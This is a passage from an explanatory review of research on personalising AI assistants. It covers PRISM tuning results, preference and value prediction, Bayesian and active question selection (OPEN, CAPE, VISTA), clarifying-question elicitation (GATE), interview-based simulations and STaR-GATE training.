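| Generic model with a description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Most of the benefit came from tuning on PRISM's ratings at all, rather than from tuning to the individual. These shares imply that participants choosing between only the two tuned models would have picked the individually tuned one about 53% of the time, an advantage at the edge of statistical significance. After full conversations, participants rated the individually tuned model 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale, but the two models didn't differ detectably in how often participants ranked them first.

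Models with a description of the user in their instructions gave responses that did worse, on average, than those of the same kind of model without one. This result is more surprising, because many assistants personalise this way. Some participants' descriptions contained only demographics, while others also included a summary of the person's preferences written by GPT-4o.

Length explains much of this penalty. The model given a description wrote responses 44 characters shorter than the generic model's. Since 100 extra characters multiplied a response's odds by 1.57, being 44 characters shorter should multiply them by about 0.82 (1.57^(−0.44)), close to the observed 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the penalty was no longer statistically significant for first choices and rankings, but it remained for ratings. Prompting may therefore have failed here because it shortened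 the responses, and a developer who told the model to keep its usual length might see a different result.

The same arithmetic applies to the tuned models, whose responses were about 49 characters longer than the generic model's. That difference alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25, compared with observed figures of 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. Kirk and colleagues found that the individually tuned model still had a significant advantage over the generic one after they adjusted for length, and they concluded that individual personalisation has a benefit beyond longer text. But the individually tuned model had also learned from everyone else's ratings, so comparing it with the generic model can't isolate the benefit of a person's own data. A cleaner test, which PRISM-X did not include, would give participants the same model with a stranger's code.

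In both the prediction contest and PRISM-X, individual data added little to pooled data, but the two results are not independent because their personal data come from the same 2023 ratings. Researchers can't easily check this finding on other data because, according to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset in which the same user rates several responses to one prompt on a numerical scale and also answers a preference survey.

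### Predicting answers from other answers

Personal information helps much more when the task is to predict what a person will say about their values. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of prediction with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as religion, trust and family. The researchers rewrote 93,000 respondents' answers as statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave a model up to 200 of one person's statements and asked it to predict that person's answers to 39 other questions.

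The table shows accuracy when similar answers are grouped together, for example into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied".

| Method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer in the survey | none | 65.0% |
| Vote among the most similar of 1,600 respondents | 200 statements | 70.4% |
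| Vote among the most similar of all respondents | 200 statements | 73.7% |
| Small Llama model trained on the survey | 200 statements | 74.7% |

GPT-4o did worse with 200 of a person's statements than a rule that always gave the most common answer. A much smaller model reached 74.7% with the same statements after training on other people's answers. The statements contained the information needed, but GPT-4o had not learned which answers tend to go together. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

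In the two votes among similar respondents, accuracy also rose from 70.4% to 73.7% when there were more people to compare the person with, although both votes used 200 of the person's statements. The amount of evidence an assistant needs from one person therefore depends on how much it has already learned from others. Someone who rarely attends religious services probably gives religion little importance in other answers, so a system with data on thousands of such people doesn't need to ask about each point separately.

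*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preferences between AI responses. The system writes a description of what each user seems to want and groups users with similar descriptions. To score a new response, it combines several scores based on the user's own history with scores based on the most similar users. The researchers report that this step adds about 3% to the system's performance, but this also includes the benefit of averaging several scores for the user.

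Borrowing data from people who seem similar to someone helps only if they share that person's tastes. In the PRISM contest, Chen and colleagues also trained a model on the participants whose slider profiles were closest to the person's own, and found no improvement (−0.11 points). Two people who both put factuality first may still disagree about how long a response should be.

Several other differences explain why personal information added almost 10 points in the values survey and almost nothing in PRISM. A survey respondent gave 200 direct answers about their own views, whereas a PRISM participant gave a few dozen ratings that each mixed length, accuracy, tone and other qualities. Shared judgements of quality, which often determine which AI response people prefer, can't determine whether someone believes in life after death. The survey task also involves only stated preferences. Someone's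 answers about trust and religion may well predict their answers about science, but predicting which of two responses about blood-pressure tablets they will prefer requires a further inference from what they say to what they choose.

### When 25 answers help

Even a few answers can help if a researcher chooses the questions well. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans how strongly posts from the social network X express each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. Their answers often differed. For example, everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it also expressed humility.

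Each participant rated 30 posts and answered 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post. To choose the questions, the researchers first had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts. They then looked for the main patterns in how those people disagreed, and took from each pattern the question that showed it most strongly. (Methods that choose each question in light of the previous answers are the subject of the next section.)

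The researchers measured how well different predictions matched a person's own ranking of the 19 values in a post, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

- GPT-4o without further training reached 0.165.
- Another participant's ratings of the same post reached 0.201.
- GPT-4o trained on posts where people largely agreed reached 0.294.
- That trained model, combined with the person's 25 answers, reached 0.334.

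As in PRISM, a better model of what people share brought the largest gain, from 0.165 to 0.294. But the last step added 0.040, a clearer benefit than anything in the PRISM contest.

Besides the 25 answers, that last step used thousands of ratings to learn how to correct GPT-4o's predictions, and some of those corrections would apply to everyone. The test also included new posts but no new participants, so the system had already trained on other ratings by the same people. The 25 answers are nearly enough to identify a person. The gain might be smaller for a new user who had answered only the calibration questions.

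Judging whether a post expresses humility is also different from preferring a humble post, since a person may see humility in a post and not care for it. But for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted how strongly they saw it in posts. Calibration of this kind might help most with PRISM's problem of measuring a quality like safety as people perceive it. Knowing what Tomasz regards as "safe" could help an assistant make better use of his statement that safety matters less to him than other qualities.

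### Simulated users are easier to learn

Some benchmarks for personalised models give the system only four labelled pairs per user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two of them, in which the "users" are rules that a computer applies to existing ratings of responses. The simpler one has only two types of user, one that always prefers the more helpful response and one that always prefers the more honest response.

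A system only needs to learn whether such a user prefers helpfulness or honesty, and a single pair can be enough. If response A is more helpful and B is more honest, a user who picks A must be the helpful type. A pair doesn't distinguish the two types if the same response is both more helpful and more honest. But if the two values favored different responses in half of all pairs, four random pairs would identify the user's type about 94% of the time. The second benchmark has four types, so identifying a user takes slightly more evidence.

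Real people have more than two possible sets of values, and they make errors in applying them. Suppose a user picked the response that fits their type only 60% of the time, instead of always. One informative pair would identify their type correctly 60% of the time, and a system would need about 40 such pairs to be right 90% of the time. This user still has one of only two possible sets of values, whereas Tomasz's weight on length could be anywhere in a wide range and changes with what he is asking about.

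## How does a system choose which question to ask next?

Some questions reveal more about a person than others, and a system that picks its questions badly may exhaust the person's patience before it learns much. Active elicitation tries to avoid this by choosing each question in light of the answers so far. Most versions follow the same loop:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the weights the person might have, usually based on data about other people.
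2. Score each candidate question by how useful its answer is likely to be.
3. Ask the question with the best score.
4. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lower the probability of the others.
5. Return to step 2, or stop if no remaining question is worth asking.

The idea predates language models. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is expected to provide. Market researchers use a similar approach in adaptive conjoint analysis, where people choose between products that differ in attributes such as price and brand, and their earlier choices determine which products they see next. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000) applied the approach to decisions made on one person's behalf. Their system starts with a distribution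 over utility functions, which could come from similar people, and chooses the question expected to improve the decision most. It stops once the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation is small enough.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

To score questions, a system first needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over every set of weights the person might have, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 0.8 the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, and at certainty it is 0. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

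EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ_y P(y given q) · H(θ given y and q)

Here θ stands for the person's weights and y for a possible answer.

Suppose an assistant has two equally likely profiles of Tomasz. In one he wants detail on anything to do with his family's health, and in the other he wants short answers to everything. The assistant can show him a long and a short response about his mother's tablets. He would pick the long one with probability 0.8 under the detail profile and 0.2 under the brevity profile. Or it can show him two responses of nearly the same length about a cold remedy. He would pick the longer one with probability 0.6 under the detail profile and 0.5 under the brevity profile.

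Whichever response he picks for the tablets, one profile ends up with a probability of 0.8. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722, so the gain is 0.278 bits. For the cold remedy, picking the longer response would raise the detail profile's probability to only 0.545, and picking the shorter one would lower it to 0.444. The average entropy afterwards is 0.993 bits, a gain of about 0.007.

Tomasz's answer about the cold remedy is harder to guess than his answer about the tablets, even for someone who knows his profile, but that alone doesn't make it useful to learn. A system that always asked the question whose answer it could least predict would rate the two questions almost equally, since both answers look much like a coin toss in advance. The answer about the tablets is unpredictable because the system doesn't know which profile is right, while nearly all the unpredictability about the cold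 remedy comes from noise in his choices.

If Tomasz picks the long response about the tablets, Bayes' rule gives the detail profile a probability of

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If he then picks the long response in another pair with the same probabilities, it rises to

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

If he instead picks the short response the second time, the probability goes back to 0.50 and the assistant is less certain than it was after one answer. Expected information gain is an average over possible answers, so a good question can still leave the system more uncertain. The second pair also has a lower expected gain than the first, 0.18 bits compared with 0.278. A system can stop asking when the expected gain of the best remaining question falls below some threshold.

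### Answers that would change nothing

A question can have a high expected information gain and still be useless for the decision at hand. Suppose the assistant must now answer another question about the tablets, and that the responses it could give are worth this much to Tomasz on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Response | If he wants detail | If he wants brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 6 |
| Short | 4 | 7 |

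With both profiles equally likely, the long response is worth 8 on average and the short one 5.5. The assistant could first ask the question that yields 0.278 bits. If the answer points to detail, the long response is still better. It is also better if the answer points to brevity, since it is then worth 6.8 and the short one 6.4. The assistant would give the long response whatever he said, so asking would only waste his time.

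The decision value of a question is the expected worth of the best response after the answer, minus the worth of the best response now. In this example it is zero, but a system that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon. If Tomasz answered two such questions and both answers pointed to brevity, the short response would be worth 6.8 and the long one 6.2. The pair therefore has some value (0.2 points on average), even though one question alone has none.

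Chajewska and colleagues chose questions by decision value, but most recent systems use information gain or something close to it. Information gain is easier to calculate, because it doesn't require knowing what the assistant might do or how much the person would like each result. It also makes sense when the assistant will use the profile for many unforeseeable requests. For a single request, though, it can lead the assistant to ask about things that won't affect the response.

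### Letting a language model propose the questions

Older methods needed someone to list the features that matter in advance, which is manageable for cars but harder for news articles or AI responses. A language model can supply that list, or it can make up its own questions as it goes, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023).

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested a system that used yes/no questions to work out which of ten products a shopper wanted. GPT-4 wrote eight candidate questions and judged which answers would fit each product. The system then calculated which question would leave the lowest expected entropy, and asked it. Ten equally likely products have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and a yes/no answer can provide at most one bit, so even perfect questions can't guarantee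 the right product in fewer than four. Over 150 tasks, three questions chosen by calculation worked better than four that GPT-4 chose by itself. But GPT-4 also played the shoppers, so its predictions of their answers were probably more accurate than they would be for real shoppers.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tested a similar combination on real people. Their system, OPEN, learned which news articles someone would rather read:

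- GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance.
- OPEN gave each feature's weight a bell-shaped distribution around zero, wider for features that GPT-4 had ranked higher. It then drew many possible sets of weights, which the researchers call personas.
- It considered comparisons between options that each have two of the ten features, and chose the comparison with the highest expected information gain. There are 45 such options and 990 ways to pair them.
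- GPT-4 turned the comparison into an ordinary question and wrote an example article for each option.
- After the answer, OPEN gave more weight to the personas that made it likely, drew new ones around them and started again.

About 40 crowdworkers tried each version of the system for five minutes. They then chose one article from each of 15 pairs, based on headlines and opening lines from the New York Times. Handa and colleagues scored each version by how much its predictions improved and how early the improvement came.

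OPEN did best. When the same Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons improved them more than GPT-4's did. The Bayesian model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same questions and answers, so part of OPEN's advantage comes from making better use of the answers. None of the versions picked comparisons at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the information calculation itself adds.

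Some participants saw only a list of each option's features, without GPT-4's wording, and the predictions for them were much worse. One wrote that they had been "thoroughly confused". Calculations of expected information gain assume that the person understands the question, so even the question with the highest expected gain can produce answers that are mostly noise if it confuses them.

Participants also ranked the ten features by importance. Handa and colleagues converted the ranks into weights and found that these predicted choices poorly. They see this as a warning against relying on written specifications, because stating weights is harder than ranking features. This result is weaker evidence that people misjudge what matters to them, since predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced OPEN's learned weights to ranks.

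### Fewer weights to learn

OPEN has ten weights to learn for each person. A system could need fewer if it knew which features people tend to like together. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn this from other people's choices. They keep the weighted sum from earlier but learn the features from data. The method starts with a table showing which response each person preferred in each pair. It then looks for a small number of patterns that can be combined in different proportions for each person to reproduce the table. Some of the patterns were easy to name, such as informal against formal and concise against elaborate. Using more than about six brought little improvement.

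For a new user the patterns stay fixed, and the system only has to estimate the coefficients λ, which give the user's weight on each pattern. In each round it picks the pair for which its prediction could be furthest wrong, given what it still doesn't know about λ. If d is the difference between two responses on the patterns, the score is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

where H records the kinds of difference that earlier pairs have already tested. The score is high when d is a kind of difference that earlier pairs hardly covered. If Tomasz has made several choices between formal and informal responses, another such pair scores low and one that differs in detail scores higher. The system doesn't have to search a stock of existing pairs, because it can calculate the most useful difference and have a language model write two responses that differ in that way.

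With simulated users, 15 pairs chosen like this gave predictions as good as those from more than 40 random pairs. However, these users were simple. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring long or short responses.

The method also needs several people's judgements of the same pair. PRISM lacks these because participants wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models fill in the missing judgements. On this extended dataset, responses tailored using ten answers beat untailored ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for responses from a model prompted with the participant's written wishes. Both figures depend on a language model's predictions of what each participant would prefer.

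Shenfeld and colleagues then ran a study with 28 real volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's coefficients. The other 15 were between a GPT-4o response and a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

This result is encouraging, especially because the patterns came entirely from simulated users. But the study compared adapted responses with ordinary ones. It did not compare chosen questions with random ones, so the reduction from 40 pairs to 15 has been shown only in simulation. Volunteers could also prefer adapted responses for qualities that most people like. To rule that out, each volunteer would need to compare the response adapted to them with one adapted to another volunteer.

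### Asking about one preference to learn about another

A system can also ask directly how much someone wants a quality. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, do this for users with no history. Each task has 15 possible criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about only two to four of them. The system can ask at most five questions, so it has to infer how much the user cares about the remaining criteria.

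The system CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from other users' complete profiles, and uses these patterns to choose its next question. It might start by asking two people about conversational tone. If one strongly wants it, CAPE asks next about humour, and if the other wants to avoid it, CAPE asks about formal definitions. CAPE also uses the answers to update its predictions for criteria it never asks about. Its model is a form of linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

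Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four kinds of question, with 100 problems each and 50 simulated users per problem. They compared it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, and with a method that asks nothing and assumes every user has average preferences. On their scale, 0 is a response written with no information about preferences and 100 is one written with the user's full profile.

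| Type of question | Ask nothing, use the average | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematical | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

On average, CAPE scored 80.8, the reinforcement learning model 68.5, and asking no questions 75.5. CAPE's five well-chosen questions therefore added only about five points to what the system could already predict from general information about people. In three of the four domains, the reinforcement learning model scored lower than it would have without asking anything. On the mathematical problems, it asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

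Choosing questions adaptively accounts for only a small part of CAPE's gain. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap to a full profile, compared with 21% for five random ones. Six random questions did as well as five adaptive ones. When Bose and colleagues removed what CAPE had learned about which preferences go together, its performance stayed close to the average however many questions it asked. If this holds for real users, a developer with limited resources should collect good data about many people before working on question selection.

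Another comparison in the same study shows why adapting to the user's answers isn't enough. A language model trained to be more interactive changed its next question in response to different answers 28–44% of the time, not far below CAPE's 39–62%. Yet it scored only 20–26, because it kept asking about general matters such as the user's background.

### Choosing questions for the answers they predict

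A system that will use a profile only to predict certain answers doesn't need to learn everything about the person. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much its answer should reveal about the answers to a set of target questions. This score is closer to decision value than ordinary information gain is, because it excludes information that doesn't affect the targets.

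VISTA turns a person's answers into an estimate of 32 numbers that summarise their values, each with a margin of uncertainty. It draws 64 possible versions of the person from this estimate. It then scores each unasked question by how much the answer would narrow down the target answers across those versions, and asks the one with the highest score. It stops when the highest remaining score falls below a set fraction of that person's highest score at the start.

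Xu and colleagues tested this on the recorded answers of 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. VISTA could choose from 131 questions and predicted eight held-out answers per respondent. Asking one question achieved 43.5% of the improvement in prediction possible with a respondent's full set of answers, and asking two achieved 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, having achieved about 94% of the improvement.

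In a related test, a respondent's full answers raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%, so 94% of the gain is only about six percentage points. VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and general beliefs about the world. It stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions with 62.5% of the gain from full answers, and that full gain was only about two points.

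The standard method for adaptive questionnaires, which many exams use, stopped slightly earlier on the World Values Survey but achieved less than half of the possible improvement. It places each person on a single scale, which may suit ability in one subject, but one number can't represent a person's views on religion, science and immigration. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of question choice, because each method also had its own way of making predictions from the answers.

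VISTA looked up the answers that real people had given when they filled in the whole survey, instead of asking them questions live. Someone asked eight questions that jump from religion to science might answer some of them differently. VISTA also uses stated preferences to predict other stated preferences. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that values predict behaviour only modestly, and they leave open whether the profile would help with concrete dilemmas.

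### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Of these systems, only OPEN's questions have been shown to work better than another system's when people answer them live. Simulated users are popular because they are cheap, never get tired, and have true preferences that the researcher can look up. For a study of question selection, though, it matters most whether they answer as a particular person would.

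In PRISM-X, even when GPT-4o could read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model in only 40.1% of trials, compared with 68.8% for the participant's own ratings. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the participants and hold the conversations itself, as a simulated user does in an elicitation study. It then picked the favourite in 32.3% of trials, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

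The simulations were much better at averages, and over all trials they came close to reproducing how strongly participants as a group preferred each model. A researcher could therefore use simulated users to find out which of several models people prefer overall, but the simulations were weakest for individuals, whose values elicitation is meant to learn.

The simulated users also had biases that could mislead a study of question selection. They chose the first-listed model as best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed in 7.2%, whereas real participants slightly favoured the last. In a pairwise choice, a bias like this looks like a preference unless the researcher varies the order. The simulated users were also more likely to repeat details from their profiles word for word. If a system asks such a user about a criterion, it may get back a sentence the researcher wrote into the profile,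 whereas a real person might never have thought about that criterion.

Conversations by different simulated users in the same domain were also far more alike than those of different real participants. This could matter for a system like CAPE, which relies on correlations between preferences across a population. If simulated people are more alike or more stereotyped than real ones, it will be easier for the system to infer preferences it didn't ask about.

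When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement learning model started to invent things that the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted these inventions. They therefore used simulated users that answer briefly and volunteer nothing. They also note that people have checked how realistic the benchmark's simulations are. But a realistic answer may still differ from the one a particular person would have given.

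Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt to make GPT-4o play each participant. They point to newer simulators that learn from people's actual behaviour and might do better. Until someone shows that simulators match the individuals they imitate, claims such as "15 questions are enough" apply only to simulated users.

### If the preferences themselves move

Most of these systems assume that a person has one fixed set of weights and that any inconsistency in their answers is noise. Keswani and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for moral judgements in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They argue that active methods need stable preferences that don't change with the order of questions, a model that can represent those preferences, and fairly limited noise. In their simulations, active selection remained useful when departures from these conditions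 were small, but when the conditions failed badly enough, it did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. These results also come from simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

Underestimating noise makes a system too confident. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to Tomasz picking the long response under the detail profile and 0.2 under the brevity profile, but he answers carelessly and the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4. After two long choices, the assistant gives the detail profile a probability of 0.94, when the correct figure is 0.69. It may then stop asking questions because it calculates that more answers would add little information.

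A real change of mind causes a different error. Suppose Tomasz prefers short answers and chooses them five times in a row. Then his mother falls ill, and he starts choosing long ones. With the assistant's original probabilities, he would have to choose long answers five times to bring the two profiles back to equal probability, and seven times for the detail profile to reach 0.94. Meanwhile, the assistant would treat his new preference as a series of mistakes. Giving less weight to old answers would let it adapt faster, but it would also react more to ordinary noise.

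Active selection can make unstable answers a bigger problem. As a system learns to predict the easy choices, it is increasingly left uncertain about the choices that the person also finds close. Participants in the kidney studies tended to change their answers on these close choices. Random questions would include more easy cases, which are less informative in theory but give steadier answers.

The order of questions matters too if people construct their preferences while answering. In the example from CAPE, a person who rejects conversational tone gets a question about formal definitions, and a person who welcomes it gets one about humour. If the first answer was an accident, the system might never ask about humour and instead infer a low value for it from data on other people. If answering a question about formality also makes people think formality is important, two people who started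 out alike could end up with different profiles.

A simple check would be to repeat an earlier question in a slightly different form. A different answer from Tomasz a minute later would show how noisy his answers are, while one a month later might reflect a change in his preferences. But CAPE and VISTA choose only from questions they haven't yet asked. This saves the person effort if preferences are fixed and answers reliable, but it leaves the systems with no repeated answers to compare.

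## Do clarifying questions in conversation work better than self-description or examples?

CAPE and VISTA choose from a fixed list of questions. A language model can also write its own, and the person can then answer in ordinary words, with reasons and exceptions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas tested whether this approach, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), works better than having people describe their preferences or label examples.

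### What GATE tries to minimise

People have to spend some effort to tell an assistant what they want, and the assistant will still get some decisions wrong. Li and colleagues write the goal as making this total as small as possible, on average over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂)

Here s is everything the person has told the system, and C(s) is the effort it took, such as the number of words they typed. The person's own decisions are f, the system's predictions of them are f̂, and A measures how far the two disagree. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement matter.

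Suppose Tomasz could either write a description in 3 minutes, after which the system would disagree with him in 30% of cases, or answer questions for 5 minutes, after which it would disagree in 24%. If each minute adds 1 penalty point and disagreement in every case would add 50, the description totals 3 + 15 = 18 points and the questions total 5 + 12 = 17, so he should answer the questions. If disagreement in every case would add only 20, as may be true when the system is choosing articles to show him, the totals are 9 and 9.8, and he should write the description.

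Li and colleagues sort elicitation methods by whether the system reacts to earlier answers and by what the person provides:

| | The person labels examples | The person answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: label whatever examples come up | Prompting: write a description |
| Interactive | Active learning: the system picks the next example from a pool | GATE: the system makes up the next question |

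They tried three kinds of question. One of their topics was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and it produced exchanges like these:

- **Edge cases.** GPT-4 invented a situation for the person to judge. In one, someone steals from a large corporation to feed their family, although they aren't in immediate need themselves. The participant accepted this but would have objected to stealing as a way to get back at the corporation.
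- **Yes/no questions.** GPT-4 asked whether stealing is ethical if it feeds a starving child, and the participant said yes. It then asked about someone who can afford the bread but finds the store closed. The participant said no, because of the damage to the store.
- **Open-ended questions.** GPT-4 asked how circumstances such as extreme hunger affect the ethics of stealing bread. The participant replied that stealing is wrong, but that stealing to survive isn't immoral.

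Participants could add as much detail as they liked to any answer, so even a yes/no question could bring out a reason.

### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The other two topics were which online articles a person would like to read and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences, labelling examples or answering GPT-4's questions, and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 used each person's input to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

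The three kinds of question beat written descriptions in 6 of the 10 comparisons that Li and colleagues counted, or 7 of 10 when speed of learning also counted. Yes/no questions came out ahead on every topic. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

The comparison with examples is narrower, because only the article topic had a ready pool of examples to label. On that topic, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling articles, whether the articles were random or picked by the system for variety. In moral reasoning, the topic closest to personal values, no kind of question had a significant advantage over a written description, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

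The email topic shows how questions can help. Predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse there than predictions made with no information about the participant. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". The participant had probably described the addresses that came to mind, then recognised another acceptable kind on seeing it. A question about an address ending in ".edu" would have revealed the exception before the system relied on the rule.

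People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, those describing their taste in articles rated completeness at 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For those describing their views on stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

The experiment may have made all the methods look better than they are, because participants could look back at what they had said while they judged the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with an earlier answer, but couldn't check whether they did. Participants who tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers would have been easier to predict than they would be a month later. A transcript full of specific cases gives people more to stay consistent with than a short description does, so this effect may have favoured the clarifying questions.

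### Two hours of questions

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An AI interviewer asked fixed questions about their lives and views, added follow-up questions based on their answers, and collected about 6,500 words per person. Participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves, answered surveys and played economic games for real money.

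A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then received one kind of information about a person and predicted how that person would answer questions it hadn't seen. It predicted answers to the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), scores on five personality traits, and choices in the games. Participants repeated everything two weeks later, which shows how well their first responses predicted their second.

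| Information given to the model | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

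Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time on the survey. Predictions based on the self-written paragraph were therefore barely more accurate than that guess, while the accuracy of those based on the interview was halfway between that guess and the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

The interview may have done better than the paragraph because it was far longer and covered far more subjects, rather than because it was a conversation. In the paragraph, participants described their background, personality and demographics, whereas the test covered politics, religion and confidence in institutions. Ordinary survey answers, which involve no conversation, did as well as the interview. To find out what the follow-up questions contributed, a researcher would have to compare the interview with two hours of writing on the same subjects.

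A system may also need less than a two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, about 1,300 words, kept roughly three quarters of the interview's advantage over predicting the most common answer. But a 24-minute interview might do worse, because it might cover fewer parts of a person's life than random passages from a two-hour interview.

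Interviewees stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews were most useful for questions about background, work, religion and well-being, and surveys for questions about attitudes. This may be why the two together did better than either alone.

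The last column of the table matters most for an assistant that will act on what people tell it. Rich self-reports didn't help to predict what people did with real money. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no version improved on that by more than 0.01. Predictions based on interviews and surveys correlated less with each person's choices (0.45 to 0.50) than predictions based on demographics (0.56). People's own choices correlated at 0.90 over two weeks, so they evidently had stable ways of playing that the model couldn't predict from hours of their own words.

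The model may be part of the reason, since it overestimated how much people would maximise their earnings. A smaller model trained on other participants' choices had an error of 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics alone, but it predicted nearly the same choice for everyone, so the test didn't show whether the first model was the problem.

Critics have found that a model simulating an individual often falls back on a generic person or a stereotype. Park and colleagues tested their own simulations for this problem, which Peng and colleagues had reported. A simulation based on demographics agreed with one given no information about the person 75% of the time, but with the real person only 61% of the time. A simulation based on interviews and surveys agreed with the uninformed one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Some stereotyping remained. The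 simulated people's attitudes followed their political ideology more closely than real people's did. An assistant that learned Tomasz's politics from an interview might therefore be too confident about his views on everything else.

These results come from rerunning the study with a newer model on the same participants. They show that rich self-reports still help when the model changes, but they aren't a replication with new people.

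### Teaching a model to ask

In GATE and in Park and colleagues' interviews, the model asked questions because it was instructed to. Without such instructions, language models often answer right away. This may be partly because the usual training rewards responses that look good immediately, and a question doesn't yet give the person anything.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to ask better questions by letting it learn from its own best conversations:

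1. GPT-4 reads a description of an invented person and a request, such as one for a recipe, and writes an ideal response for that person.
2. The model in training, which knows only the request, asks up to three questions. Another model plays the person and answers.
3. After ten such conversations, the researchers keep the one that makes the ideal response most probable.
4. They train the original model on the conversations they kept, then repeat the process with new people and requests.

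The score for a conversation is

log P(ideal response given the request and the conversation)

so a question earns credit only if its answer helps the model write what this person would want. Asking a vegetarian about meat would raise the score for a pasta recipe a great deal, and asking about their job probably wouldn't.

After two rounds of training, the model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone had made it worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on the responses it wrote after each conversation. When they used GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the model started to make things up, probably because those responses mentioned details that the conversation hadn't revealed.

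The researchers also included a control that many studies of personalisation lack, in which a different invented person answered the questions. The ideal response still became more probable, but by much less. Part of the benefit therefore came from information that would help with anyone, and the rest from information about the individual.

All of these people were simulated, and only ten appeared in the final test. The 72% also comes from a comparison with a model that hadn't been trained to ask questions, so it doesn't show how a few good questions compare with letting people write down what they want.

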